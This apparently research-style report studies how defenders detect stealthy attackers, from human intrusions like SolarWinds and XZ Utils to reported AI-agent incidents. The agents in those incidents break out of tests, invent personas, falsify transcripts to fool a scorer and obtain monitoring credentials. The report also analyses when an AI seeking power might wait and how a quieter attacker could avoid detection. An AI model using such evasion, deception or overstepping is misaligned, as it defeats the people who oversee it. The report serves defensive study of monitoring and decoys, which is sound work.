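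Bash and colleagues report that Alice can also send more if Willie doesn't know when to listen. The basic law assumes that he knows when a transmission would take place. If she needs only a few seconds at some point in the day, he has to search the whole day's noise.

The limit also disappears if Alice can imitate silence perfectly, because the watcher then has nothing to detect, however long he looks. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extend the law to many kinds of channel, but only those where Alice can't make a mix of other signals look like silence. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, show that such imitation is possible on more channels than researchers had assumed, especially where Alice can choose from many signals and the watcher can distinguish only a few outcomes.

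Computer networks often do not meet these conditions. A company hires people, installs software and changes its working hours, so its normal traffic keeps changing. Axelsson pointed out that applying detection theory to intrusions would require a good statistical model of normal traffic, which the field did not have. If the attacker was already inside when the company measured its traffic, its baseline for normal traffic includes the attack. Defenders should therefore expect to miss more than the square-root law predicts.

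In other cases the law makes hiding look easier than it is. It applies to activity that blends into a noisy total, but some hostile actions have no harmless equivalent. If no legitimate user ever opens a certain file, opening it once is enough to reveal the intruder, and the first formula applies again, with a high p. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by creating places with no normal activity.

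The amount of hidden activity may also be the wrong thing to measure. A DDoS attack needs volume, but a thief who already has the right password needs to log in only once, and the law puts no useful limit on a single login.

Imitation may be the most worrying exception when the attacker is an AI that already works for the defender. Alice adds a signal to noise that she doesn't control. An AI that writes a company's code or answers its email produces much of the normal activity itself, so it could replace some of its ordinary output with something hostile instead of adding to it. Bash and colleagues describe the same advantage in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files. If the sender has a complete statistical model of the files and shares a secret key with the recipient, the amount of hidden content can grow in proportion to the amount of material, rather than to its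 square root. An AI would need a very good model of its own normal behaviour to do this, and someone who read and understood the code might still notice an attack that statistical tests missed.

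## How long have careful human intruders stayed hidden?

Human spies already try to make their activity look normal, which often keeps them hidden for months. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days across all the intrusions it investigated, but 122 days for espionage. The median was also 122 days for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities. Several of them went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

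The overall median dwell time was 416 days when Mandiant published its first annual report in 2011, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* gives 205 days for 2014, 78 for 2018 and 21 for 2021. The median fell to 10 days in 2023 and has risen slightly since.

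Victims who found the intruder themselves in 2025 took a median of about nine days, while those who heard from someone else took 25. Outside warnings probably came about as late in 2024, when Google Cloud reports a median of 26 days if an outside organisation gave the warning and five if the attacker did. Help Net Security describes the 25 days as a sharp rise from 11 in 2024, but the 11 days probably includes cases where the attacker told the victim.

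### Intruders who announce themselves

A ransomware gang locks the victim's files and demands money to unlock them, so it has to reveal itself. Its dwell time ends when it has done its damage, even if the defenders had noticed nothing until then. In 2021 the median for ransomware was four days in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reports that other intrusions that year lasted 36 days.

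A rise in ransomware can therefore lower the median without anyone catching a spy sooner. Suppose four spies stay hidden for 50, 100, 150 and 200 days, which gives a median of 125 days. If three ransomware gangs then announce themselves after four days, the median of all seven cases falls to 50 days.

But ransomware does not seem to explain most of the real decline. Its share of Mandiant's cases rose from 14% in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. In 2020, 78% of ransomware intrusions and 44% of the others lasted 30 days or less. If those percentages had been the same in 2019, the increase in ransomware would have raised the share of all intrusions lasting 30 days or less only from about 49% to 53%. By 2025 ransomware had fallen back to 13% of cases, and the median was still only 14 days. Other criminals also reveal themselves by threatening to publish stolen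 data, but defenders have probably become faster at finding ordinary intruders.

Defenders have been less successful at detecting the most patient intruders. In 2021, the median intrusion went undetected for 21 days, but 8% went undetected for more than a year and a half, and half of those for more than 700 days.

### SolarWinds

Three campaigns show how investigators eventually found patient intruders. In the first, hackers whom the American government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software many large organisations use. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm FireEye, described the attack at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). In October 2019 the hackers added harmless code to Orion to test whether their changes would reach the finished product. From March 2020 they used the same method to distribute a *backdoor*,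 a hidden way into computers that installed the altered software.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoor, and the hackers went on to spy on about 100 companies and government agencies. FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, found the backdoor in December 2020, nine months after its release and 14 months after the dry run. The hackers had been inside FireEye's network for several months but were rarely active. According to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*, Mandia said they might spend three hours there one day and not return for a week.

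The first clue was an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, notes that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone. More than 100 staff then spent weeks looking for the way in. After exhausting almost every other lead, they took the SolarWinds software apart and found the hidden code.

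FireEye had an alert for suspicious phone registrations, so the clue was partly expected, but it had nothing that recognised the backdoor itself. Few organisations could have assigned 100 investigators to the case. Mandia says the other victims did not know anyone had broken in until the authorities or a business partner told them.

The 18,000 customers all had the same blind spot, because the backdoor arrived in an official update from a supplier they trusted, and standard security advice is to install such updates promptly. If each customer had instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising the backdoor, at least one would almost certainly have done so.

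### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, American security agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications companies. The agencies concluded that the group was mainly preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war rather than spying.

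Volt Typhoon relied on stolen accounts and on administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so there was little malicious software to find. Microsoft, which exposed the group in May 2023, discovered it while investigating an intrusion at an American port and then found it in other networks. That wider search could begin only after somebody had noticed a problem at one victim, and by then the group had been in some networks for years.

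### XZ Utils

Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free file-compression program. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021 and eventually became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let anyone with the right secret key run programs on an affected machine through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), it was then only weeks from entering Debian and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux.

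In *A backdoor in xz*, a post on a Linux news site, andresfreund (2024) explained that he was preparing to measure the speed of some software and wanted little else running on his computer. He saw that SSH was using a surprising amount of processing power to reject logins with wrong usernames. He traced the extra work to the compression library, and then remembered that a testing tool had reported an odd error a few weeks earlier. The discovery, he wrote, "required a lot of coincidences". Logins had also become slower, and Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured an increase from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, but this was not what he noticed first, contrary to the popular version of the story.

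Nobody had planned for this clue, and Freund was not a security researcher. Jia Tan had taken care to avoid the clues that people might expect. The backdoor stayed inactive in some of the tools programmers use to examine software, and part of it was in the packaged releases but not the public source code. When the first version caused errors in testing tools, Jia Tan released a second version to try to prevent them. The extra processing was a design flaw that a better programmer might have avoided. A superintelligence would be less likely to make that mistake, though it might make others that nobody has thought of.

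### When to use a secret weapon

Volt Typhoon held on to its access for years without using it to cause damage. Political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev offer a model of when such patience makes sense. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider an attacker who has a secret way into a target's computers and must decide each year whether to use it. Their model gives this weapon two properties:

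- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.

This is an unusual meaning of "stealth", because an attack that everyone notices can still score highly if the target cannot or does not fix the weakness.

The attacker knows how much is at stake this year but not how much will be at stake in later years. In the simplest version, the stakes are the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. The attacker picks a threshold and uses the weapon whenever the roll reaches it. If q is the chance of such a roll, G is the average gain when the attacker acts, and w is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain now, the weapon is worth

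V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose that w is 0.9, persistence is 80% and stealth is 40%. An attacker who acts on a 3 or higher has q = 4/6 and G = 4.5, so the weapon is worth 5.77. If the attacker waits for a 6, it is worth only 2.94, because the target will probably fix the weakness first. The formula gives these best thresholds for different weapons:

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest roll worth acting on |
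|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 100% | 0% | 5 |

It is better to wait when a weapon stays usable while held in reserve but is hard to use twice, or when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the stakes double with each number on the die, from 1 for a roll of 1 to 32 for a roll of 6, the owner of the weapon in the last row should wait for a 6.

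Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet depended on four previously unknown software flaws. If each flaw had a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four would last was only 66%, so its makers had reason to hurry. But they could also expect to use it for some time, because the worm sped up the centrifuges in short bursts whose effects looked like ordinary wear, and it hid the changes from the plant's control panel. It went undetected for 17 months, and the world learned of it only because the code accidentally spread beyond its target.

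By contrast, an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations and was obvious at once. The company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think that Iran felt it needed to retaliate quickly, which made the stakes high enough to justify losing the weapon.

An AI planning to seize power would have something like the weapon in the last row. It might get only one attempt, because a failure would probably reveal its aims, and success would be worth far more to it than any smaller gain. Under the model, its best choice is therefore to wait, as long as the opportunity is likely to last. If the AI expected its developer to replace or retrain it within a year, persistence would be low and it would have reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. Defenders can also lower persistence by finding and fixing weaknesses. A weapon with 80% persistence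 has only a 33% chance of lasting five years unused.

The model treats the stakes as outside the attacker's control, but a powerful AI might be able to create its own opportunity. It also assumes the attacker can estimate both properties, which may be hard without probing.

Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge how vulnerable they are by the attacks they see when little is at stake, because the most dangerous attackers may be saving their best weapons for a more important moment.

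### The campaigns nobody found

Data on how long intruders stay hidden covers only those who were found. Suppose 100 intruders break into networks. Defenders catch 60 careless ones after ten days each and ten careful ones after 200 days each, and never find the other 30. The median dwell time (the time from break-in to detection) of the 70 known cases is ten days. It would still be ten days if 3,000 intruders had gone undiscovered instead of 30.

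Mandiant's figures also include an intrusion only after someone finds it, so one that began in January 2025 and stays hidden for three years cannot appear until 2028. If long espionage campaigns are becoming more common, the current figures will understate how long they last. Even when investigators find an old intrusion, they may have trouble dating it, because the victim has often deleted the early logs.

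Other biases may make the typical intrusion look longer than it is. Dramatic cases like SolarWinds get a lot of attention, and an organisation that quickly deals with a minor intrusion may never hire Mandiant. The median for all intrusions, including those too minor to report, could therefore be shorter than 14 days. But we would learn little from these missing cases about the most careful intruders, who matter most for judging what a superintelligence could do.

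The number of undiscovered backdoors like the one in XZ Utils depends on how likely people are to find them. There are about nine undiscovered backdoors for every known one if people find one in ten, but only about one for every nine known if they find nine in ten. One discovery is not enough to establish whether the chance of finding them is low or high. The coincidences that led Freund to the backdoor seem to suggest that it is low. However, thousands of engineers use Linux and investigate odd behaviour in it, so it may have been quite likely that somebody would find the backdoor eventually, even though it was very unlikely that Freund in particular would find it that month.

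Investigations that begin for an unrelated reason provide better evidence. Scott Runnells, a technical director at Mandiant, told SecurityWeek that when a client called the firm about a noisy intruder, such as one mining cryptocurrency on its computers, it was not uncommon for investigators to find a second, stealthier one. In 2021 a quarter of the networks Mandiant investigated contained more than one group of intruders, though some of those groups were working together.

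In principle, researchers could use such accidents to estimate how many intruders remain hidden. If they examined 1,000 networks because of noisy cryptocurrency thieves and found unrelated spies in 50, that would suggest that at least 5% of similar networks contain spies. The figure for all networks might be lower, because networks that let in one intruder are probably easier for others to enter. The estimate would still miss any spies skilled enough to go unrecognised during a full investigation.

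## How visible have AI attackers been so far?

AI *agents* are systems that carry out a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Whoever runs an agent can keep a transcript of everything it did, often including the reasoning it wrote down along the way, which gives investigators a record they rarely have for human spies. Few AI attacks have been documented so far, though, and most of those come from tests by researchers and AI companies.

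### Contests on practice networks

Balassone and colleagues ran 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. Half took place on a practice network of about 20 machines modelled on a technology company, and half on a "military" network of about 15 machines with strong barriers between its parts. Every attacker ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. Half of the defenders ran on the same model and half on a much smaller one. Each attacker had about five and a half hours.

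The defenders noticed 13 of the 20 attackers, taking between eight minutes and two hours. The median was 30 minutes, compared with 14 days for the human intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but these defenders had half an hour to prepare and only one small network to guard. Balassone and colleagues write that three attackers escaped detection, but their list of results has four. The list gives no detection time for the other three contests, which ended in a crash, a stalemate and an early finish by the defender.

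Most of the attackers gave themselves away by scanning the network or guessing passwords. But one attacker on the military network made more than 80,000 password guesses, and its defender never noticed. A defender with even a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each guess would miss them all only about once in 3,000 times, which suggests that this defender had a blind spot.

The detection times may also make the defenders look faster than they were. Balassone and colleagues measured the time to the first alert, log entry or response, which may have come before the defender recognised an attack.

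All ten attackers on the company network succeeded, and noticing them sooner made no obvious difference:

| Time until detection | Defender | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Small model | 12 |
| 21 minutes | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | Opus 4.6 | 6 |
| 35 minutes | Small model | 6 |
| 49 minutes | Opus 4.6 | 2 |
| 2 hours | Small model | 10 |
| 2 hours | Opus 4.6 | 3 |
| Never | Opus 4.6 | 8 |
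| Never | Small model | 11 |
| Never | Small model | 10 |

The three attackers that nobody noticed took over about ten machines each on average, and the other seven took over about six. Detection may have helped the defenders, but ten contests are too few to be sure.

Early detection achieved so little partly because the defenders often responded badly. Some locked themselves out of their own systems. Another ran a script to protect the company's Windows computers and accidentally left a readable password behind, which the attacker used. Some detections also came too late to matter. One attacker gained full control in 84 minutes, while two of the defenders on this network took about two hours to notice anything.

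What the defenders did beforehand mattered more. Where they left the preset passwords on their security tools, the attackers took over the tools and used them. Where they changed those passwords, the attackers got much less far. The layout of the network mattered even more, and no attacker on the military network took a single machine while its defender was still working. (One attacker took two after its defender had finished.)

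It is less clear how long the military network would have held. In earlier tests by the same research group, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, for the military one. The contests ended long before that. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans.

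If they are wrong, the military network is still a good example of useful delay. The attackers were stuck at the outer barriers, where they kept making noise. Six of the ten defenders noticed them within 90 minutes, which would have left most of the 48 hours for a response, while defenders on the company network did not have that much time.

In the earlier tests, adding AI defenders also cut the attackers' success rate to 55% or less, and to zero on some networks. In one of those tests, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the large one, but in the 20 contests it noticed four attackers out of ten, while Opus 4.6 noticed nine. A model's size is evidently not a reliable guide to how quickly it will spot an attack.

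### Four days at the AI Security Institute

Agents have since acted against real targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, was measuring how well seven models could hack a practice network. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

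The actions began on 25 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from a separate fake account. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

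AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Tor makes it hard for the recipient to trace a sender, but Tor traffic is easy to spot for anyone monitoring the sender's network. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and it mentions no alert besides the Tor traffic. Without that traffic, the agents might have continued for much longer.

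The outsiders probably noticed the attack before AISI did, because the agent was still running when people challenged its code, and AISI shut it down within an hour of its own alert. But the maintainer and Demir could see only a suspicious contributor. They could not have known that it was an AI in a government test, and they could not have switched it off even if they had known.

The alert led AISI to a single run. Staff had to search the records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, to find the other nine. Having transcripts gave them an advantage over someone investigating human spies, who can't read a complete account of what every suspect has been doing.

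The AISI agent also spent at most four days trying to win a stranger's trust. Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years before planting a backdoor in it. We can therefore learn little from the agent's failure about how a more patient AI would do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which included some impossible tasks, and were looking for ways to cheat. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's subsequent technical report.

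| Date (2026) | Trace | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents left each other messages and used the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI | Agents continued to do both in June |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's security monitoring | On-call staff linked the scan to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
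| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made a server fail | OpenAI's monitoring | Staff found that an intruder had taken control of the server and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security monitoring | Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July |
| 19 July | Accounts on OpenAI's research network behaved unusually | OpenAI's security monitoring | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
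| 20 July | Agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's investigators | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble from these agents three times before the break-in, the first time more than six weeks earlier. On 27 June, staff worked out that the agents were using a server as an improvised message board. But according to OpenAI, when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or appreciate how important the messages were.

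The signs were probably harder to interpret because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. A scan that would be alarming on an office network could look like part of the exercise. This is a particular danger with AI because companies have good reasons to let agents test defences, search for software flaws and manage computers. Much of what a hostile agent did in one of these jobs would look like legitimate work.

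Staff responded to the server failure quickly but too narrowly. They took the server offline the same day, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw that the agents had used, but they treated the problem mainly as a weakness in the server. The agents still tended to look for such weaknesses, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

Hugging Face had no such background, and it recognised the intrusion as hostile. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals that together revealed the attack. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The agents first obtained data from the company's production systems early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any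 day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Two days is fast compared with most human intrusions, but OpenAI found that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. In Schwartau's terms, detection and reaction took several times as long as the protection lasted.

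Most of the agents had already gone by the time Hugging Face locked the intruders out, so something other than its response may have limited the damage. Two staff from METR, an AI testing organisation, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Something outside the agents' control probably shut them down, but METR could not establish what.

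### A week to find the source

Hugging Face could protect itself without identifying the intruder, but only OpenAI could turn the agents off. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI had carried it out but not which one. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack while investigating an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own research systems. At first, nobody had any reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. The investigators then found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. It took the two companies a week from the lockout on 13 July to put this evidence together.

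OpenAI's hacking tests continued during that week. On 19 July, agents gained high-level control of part of its research infrastructure. A tool raised an alert that day, and less than three hours later the agents also obtained credentials for the tool's sensors. Those credentials would be useful to an agent that wanted to stop its overseers from seeing what it was doing.

The delay could have had political consequences too. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July left open the possibility that it was. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, but this may not work well for AI. When Balassone and colleagues told the same model to imitate five different groups, all five versions began their attacks the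 same way.

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack, which meant analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It says this would normally have taken days.

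The company that supplies an AI can sometimes see an attack that the victims have missed. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models and traced it to a group it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The company spent about ten days mapping the campaign while banning accounts and warning the victims.

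The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, so Claude had no apparent reason to hide anything from Anthropic. The hackers did have a reason to hide, but they were sending their instructions through Anthropic's service, which Anthropic could monitor. No supplier is watching when an attacker runs an openly available model on private computers, or when an AI has copied itself to a machine its developer doesn't control.

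### Were the agents trying to hide?

The AI attackers apparently did not try to hide on the practice networks. Balassone and colleagues saw no attempts to disguise traffic or destroy evidence, although several of the groups that the attackers were imitating are known for doing so. However, in eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attackers took over a tool that the defenders used to manage their computers, and commands sent through it looked like routine administration. All three attackers that escaped detection on that network had done this, but so had five that the defenders caught. The attackers may have chosen the tool only because it was a convenient way to control many machines at once.

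The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more complicated case. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. Hugging Face also refers to "decoy activity", which suggests some actions were distractions, but the company does not describe them.

Inside OpenAI, many of the agents certainly did try to deceive somebody. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if it found that they had cheated. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it studied were interested in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% managed to falsify small parts of them, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. In every case METR saw where an agent gave a reason, it wanted to fool the scorer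 rather than a human. (OpenAI was not in fact using a scorer that read transcripts.)

They were much less careful with their reasoning, which they wrote out in plain language. One agent that came across the message board wrote "We've found other agents!", and others described step by step how they planned to deceive the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents probably didn't fear discovery by humans, since they left so much evidence on their developer's own server.

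METR's investigators found only small and obvious falsifications, but they point out that a more skilful one would have been harder to find. They also relied on AI to search more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it missed some cases that they later found themselves. A few agents may have hidden from humans successfully, though there is no sign of this in what the other agents wrote.

The AISI agent deceived humans by inventing people and by altering its earlier posts after someone challenged them. AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, and finds the evidence mixed. Even if the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it still chose deception to get past him.

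In both incidents, agents hid from whoever they thought could make them fail. The OpenAI agents hid from the scorer, and the AISI agent hid from the maintainer. Neither seems to have seen the security staff as the same kind of obstacle, perhaps because the agents expected to finish the task and stop. An AI that wanted to seize power would have to consider the security staff, because they could switch it off. The incidents suggest that it would already have some of the skills it needed, including falsifying records and inventing identities.

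### What a quieter attacker would do differently

The detection times in these cases, from eight minutes to a few days, therefore apply to attackers that made little effort to avoid an alarm. A careful attacker could have avoided most of the traces that led to their discovery. It could have skipped the scan of 27 June, sent fewer messages so as not to overload a server, and stayed off Tor. It could also have left OpenAI's own systems alone after the attack on Hugging Face, and then there would have been no alert on 19 July to lead investigators to the source.

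Stealth would have made the agents less effective. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They did this partly by running risky experiments and sharing the results with the whole group. Several hundred agents can't easily cooperate this way without leaving a lot of evidence. With fewer agents and messages, they might have needed weeks for what took them days, or failed altogether. Defenders gain a real advantage by forcing attackers of this ability to choose between speed and stealth. A more capable AI would need fewer helpers and experiments, so stealth would hinder it less.

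OpenAI's main new defence is to have other AI systems read its agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI believes the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents openly described what they were doing and made no effort to keep their plans out of their reasoning. But OpenAI built the current version knowing what had happened, and an agent that could plan an attack without writing the plan down would be harder to catch. Such an agent would still have to make its actions look innocent, because the monitoring would cover those too.

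OpenAI also plans to train its models not to behave like this again. The training should make such incidents rarer, but it can correct only behaviour that a person or monitor has recognised. If noisy forms of cheating are corrected while quiet forms continue to earn rewards, a model could learn to cheat quietly. OpenAI found that rewards had already had a similar effect on cheating in general. Some agents earned rewards during training for exploring systems they should not have explored, and the research model did this more often as its training went on.

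Other defences depend less on how much noise the attacker makes. The barriers inside the military network stopped the attacker whose 80,000 guesses went unnoticed, and they would have stopped it just as well if it had made only ten. The maintainer who rejected the AISI agent's code did not need an alarm either, since maintainers normally review strangers' code before accepting it. Cleverer code might have passed his review, but a slower or quieter approach would not have avoided it.

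Quiet agents may already exist. AISI is checking its past tests for behaviour it missed at the time, and OpenAI has searched millions of records from training and testing. These searches can find an agent that nobody was watching if its transcript is accurate and the searchers recognise what they are reading. They are less likely to find one that falsified its transcript well, and they can't find one running on somebody else's computers.

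## Do honeypots, canaries and tripwires catch AI attackers?

Defenders can't read the transcript of an AI that runs on somebody else's computers, but they can plant decoys and watch whether the AI touches them. A *decoy* is a fake asset that no legitimate user needs, so any contact with it is suspicious. A *honeypot* is a decoy system or service built to attract intruders and record what they do, such as a server that seems to hold customer records. A *canary* is a decoy item, such as a fake password or file, that raises an alert when someone uses or opens it.

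Canaries are older than AI attackers. *PHANTOM* (2026) mentions a version for passwords by Juels and Rivest. A website stores several fake passwords beside each real one, all in scrambled form. A thief who steals the list and unscrambles it can't tell which password is real. With 19 fakes for each real password, a thief who logs in with one chosen at random has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm.

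A *tripwire* is a check that raises an alarm or triggers a shutdown when a system crosses a set limit, and it need not imitate anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires that would test an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told the Czech magazine Computertrends about a case outside AI, in which hackers set the freezers at a French blood bank to 100°C. Nobody at the bank had imagined such an attack, but an alarm on the temperature setting saved the blood.

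Honest users would rarely trigger a tripwire for setting a freezer to 100°C, but most tripwires need a threshold closer to normal behaviour. For instance, a limit on how much data an agent may download will sometimes stop an honest agent with a large task.

Decoys raise few false alarms because harmless activity rarely involves them. If an employee accidentally opens a fake password file once a year, and an intruder also opens it once a year, half of the alarms are real.

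The risk to the attacker also grows quickly. Suppose a tenth of the attractive targets on a large network are decoys and the attacker can't tell them apart. The chance of touching 20 targets without an alarm is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a fifth of the targets are decoys, the chance is about 1%.

Going slowly helped the password guesser a little, but it doesn't make an attacker less likely to be caught by a decoy. There is no normal activity for opening a decoy to blend in with, so touching 20 targets carries the same risk whether it takes a minute or a year. To lower that risk, the attacker has to touch fewer things or learn to recognise the decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) found that AI attackers recognise decoys much better if someone tells them what to look for.

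### An agent that had no need to explore

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to search. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tests what happens when it doesn't, using a small imitation of a company's records service. The service had one deliberate weakness, a page for programmers that displayed the real key to the records. Nearby were decoys, including a backup file with a fake key and an old internal service that seemed to be still running. The attacker was an AI agent running on a fairly small language model.

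In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key and copied the records in six requests and about a minute, without touching a decoy. The two sessions started from the same random seed and used the same number of requests and words, so they are little more than one observation. Still, it makes sense that the agent never touched a decoy, because an agent with a working key gains nothing by looking for another.

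Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the weakness had been, and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| What the programmers' page did | Thefts | Attacker identified and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returned "not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Displayed a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key, an example of what security specialists call *hardening*, stopped every theft by itself. The fake key could not prevent any more thefts, but it helped the defender detect the attacker. An attacker that finds a page missing can try something else without the defender ever learning that it was there. With the fake key in place, the defender could identify the attacker from the same failed attempt in 19 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but then tried an invalid key of its own.

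Ghifiardi simplified the experiment by telling the agent which pages to try and which address to use for copying the records, and by allowing it only eight requests. Twenty sessions without a theft are also compatible with a true theft rate of up to about 16%. A larger model might have doubted the fake key or found another way in.

Ghifiardi also tested how fast a decoy can lead to a response. On a cloud server, an attacker logged in to a honeypot, and a program used the alert to cut off the attacker's access to the records. The attacker was first refused within about a third of a second of starting to log in, despite having a valid key from Ghifiardi. Another client with legitimate access completed all 100 of its requests. Most of Schwartau's nine minutes were spent getting a person to a computer, and defenders can automate the response only if they trust the alarm.

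### When the harmless visitor is also an AI

A false alarm in one of Ghifiardi's own tests gives a reason for doubt. He ran a group of attacking agents against the service alongside one legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions. The legitimate agent visited the programmers' page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. The system blocked five agents in that test, so one alarm in five was false. In a later test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the bait but didn't use it.

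No legitimate user needs the decoy in these cases either, but AI agents often open things they don't need, which people rarely do. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, writes that coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including canaries, and that customers ask how to tell a developer's agent from an attacker's. CraftedSignal (2026) summarises an analysis by the security firm Sophos, which found that harmless coding agents also frequently set off ordinary security alarms designed for intruders, partly because the agents try one approach after another until something works.

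Even a small chance of a mistake can produce many false alarms when there are many agents. Suppose the company with the fake password file now runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 opens the file. That adds 365 false alarms a year. With one intruder a year, the share of alarms that are real falls from a half to about one in 367, and staff will soon stop treating them as urgent.

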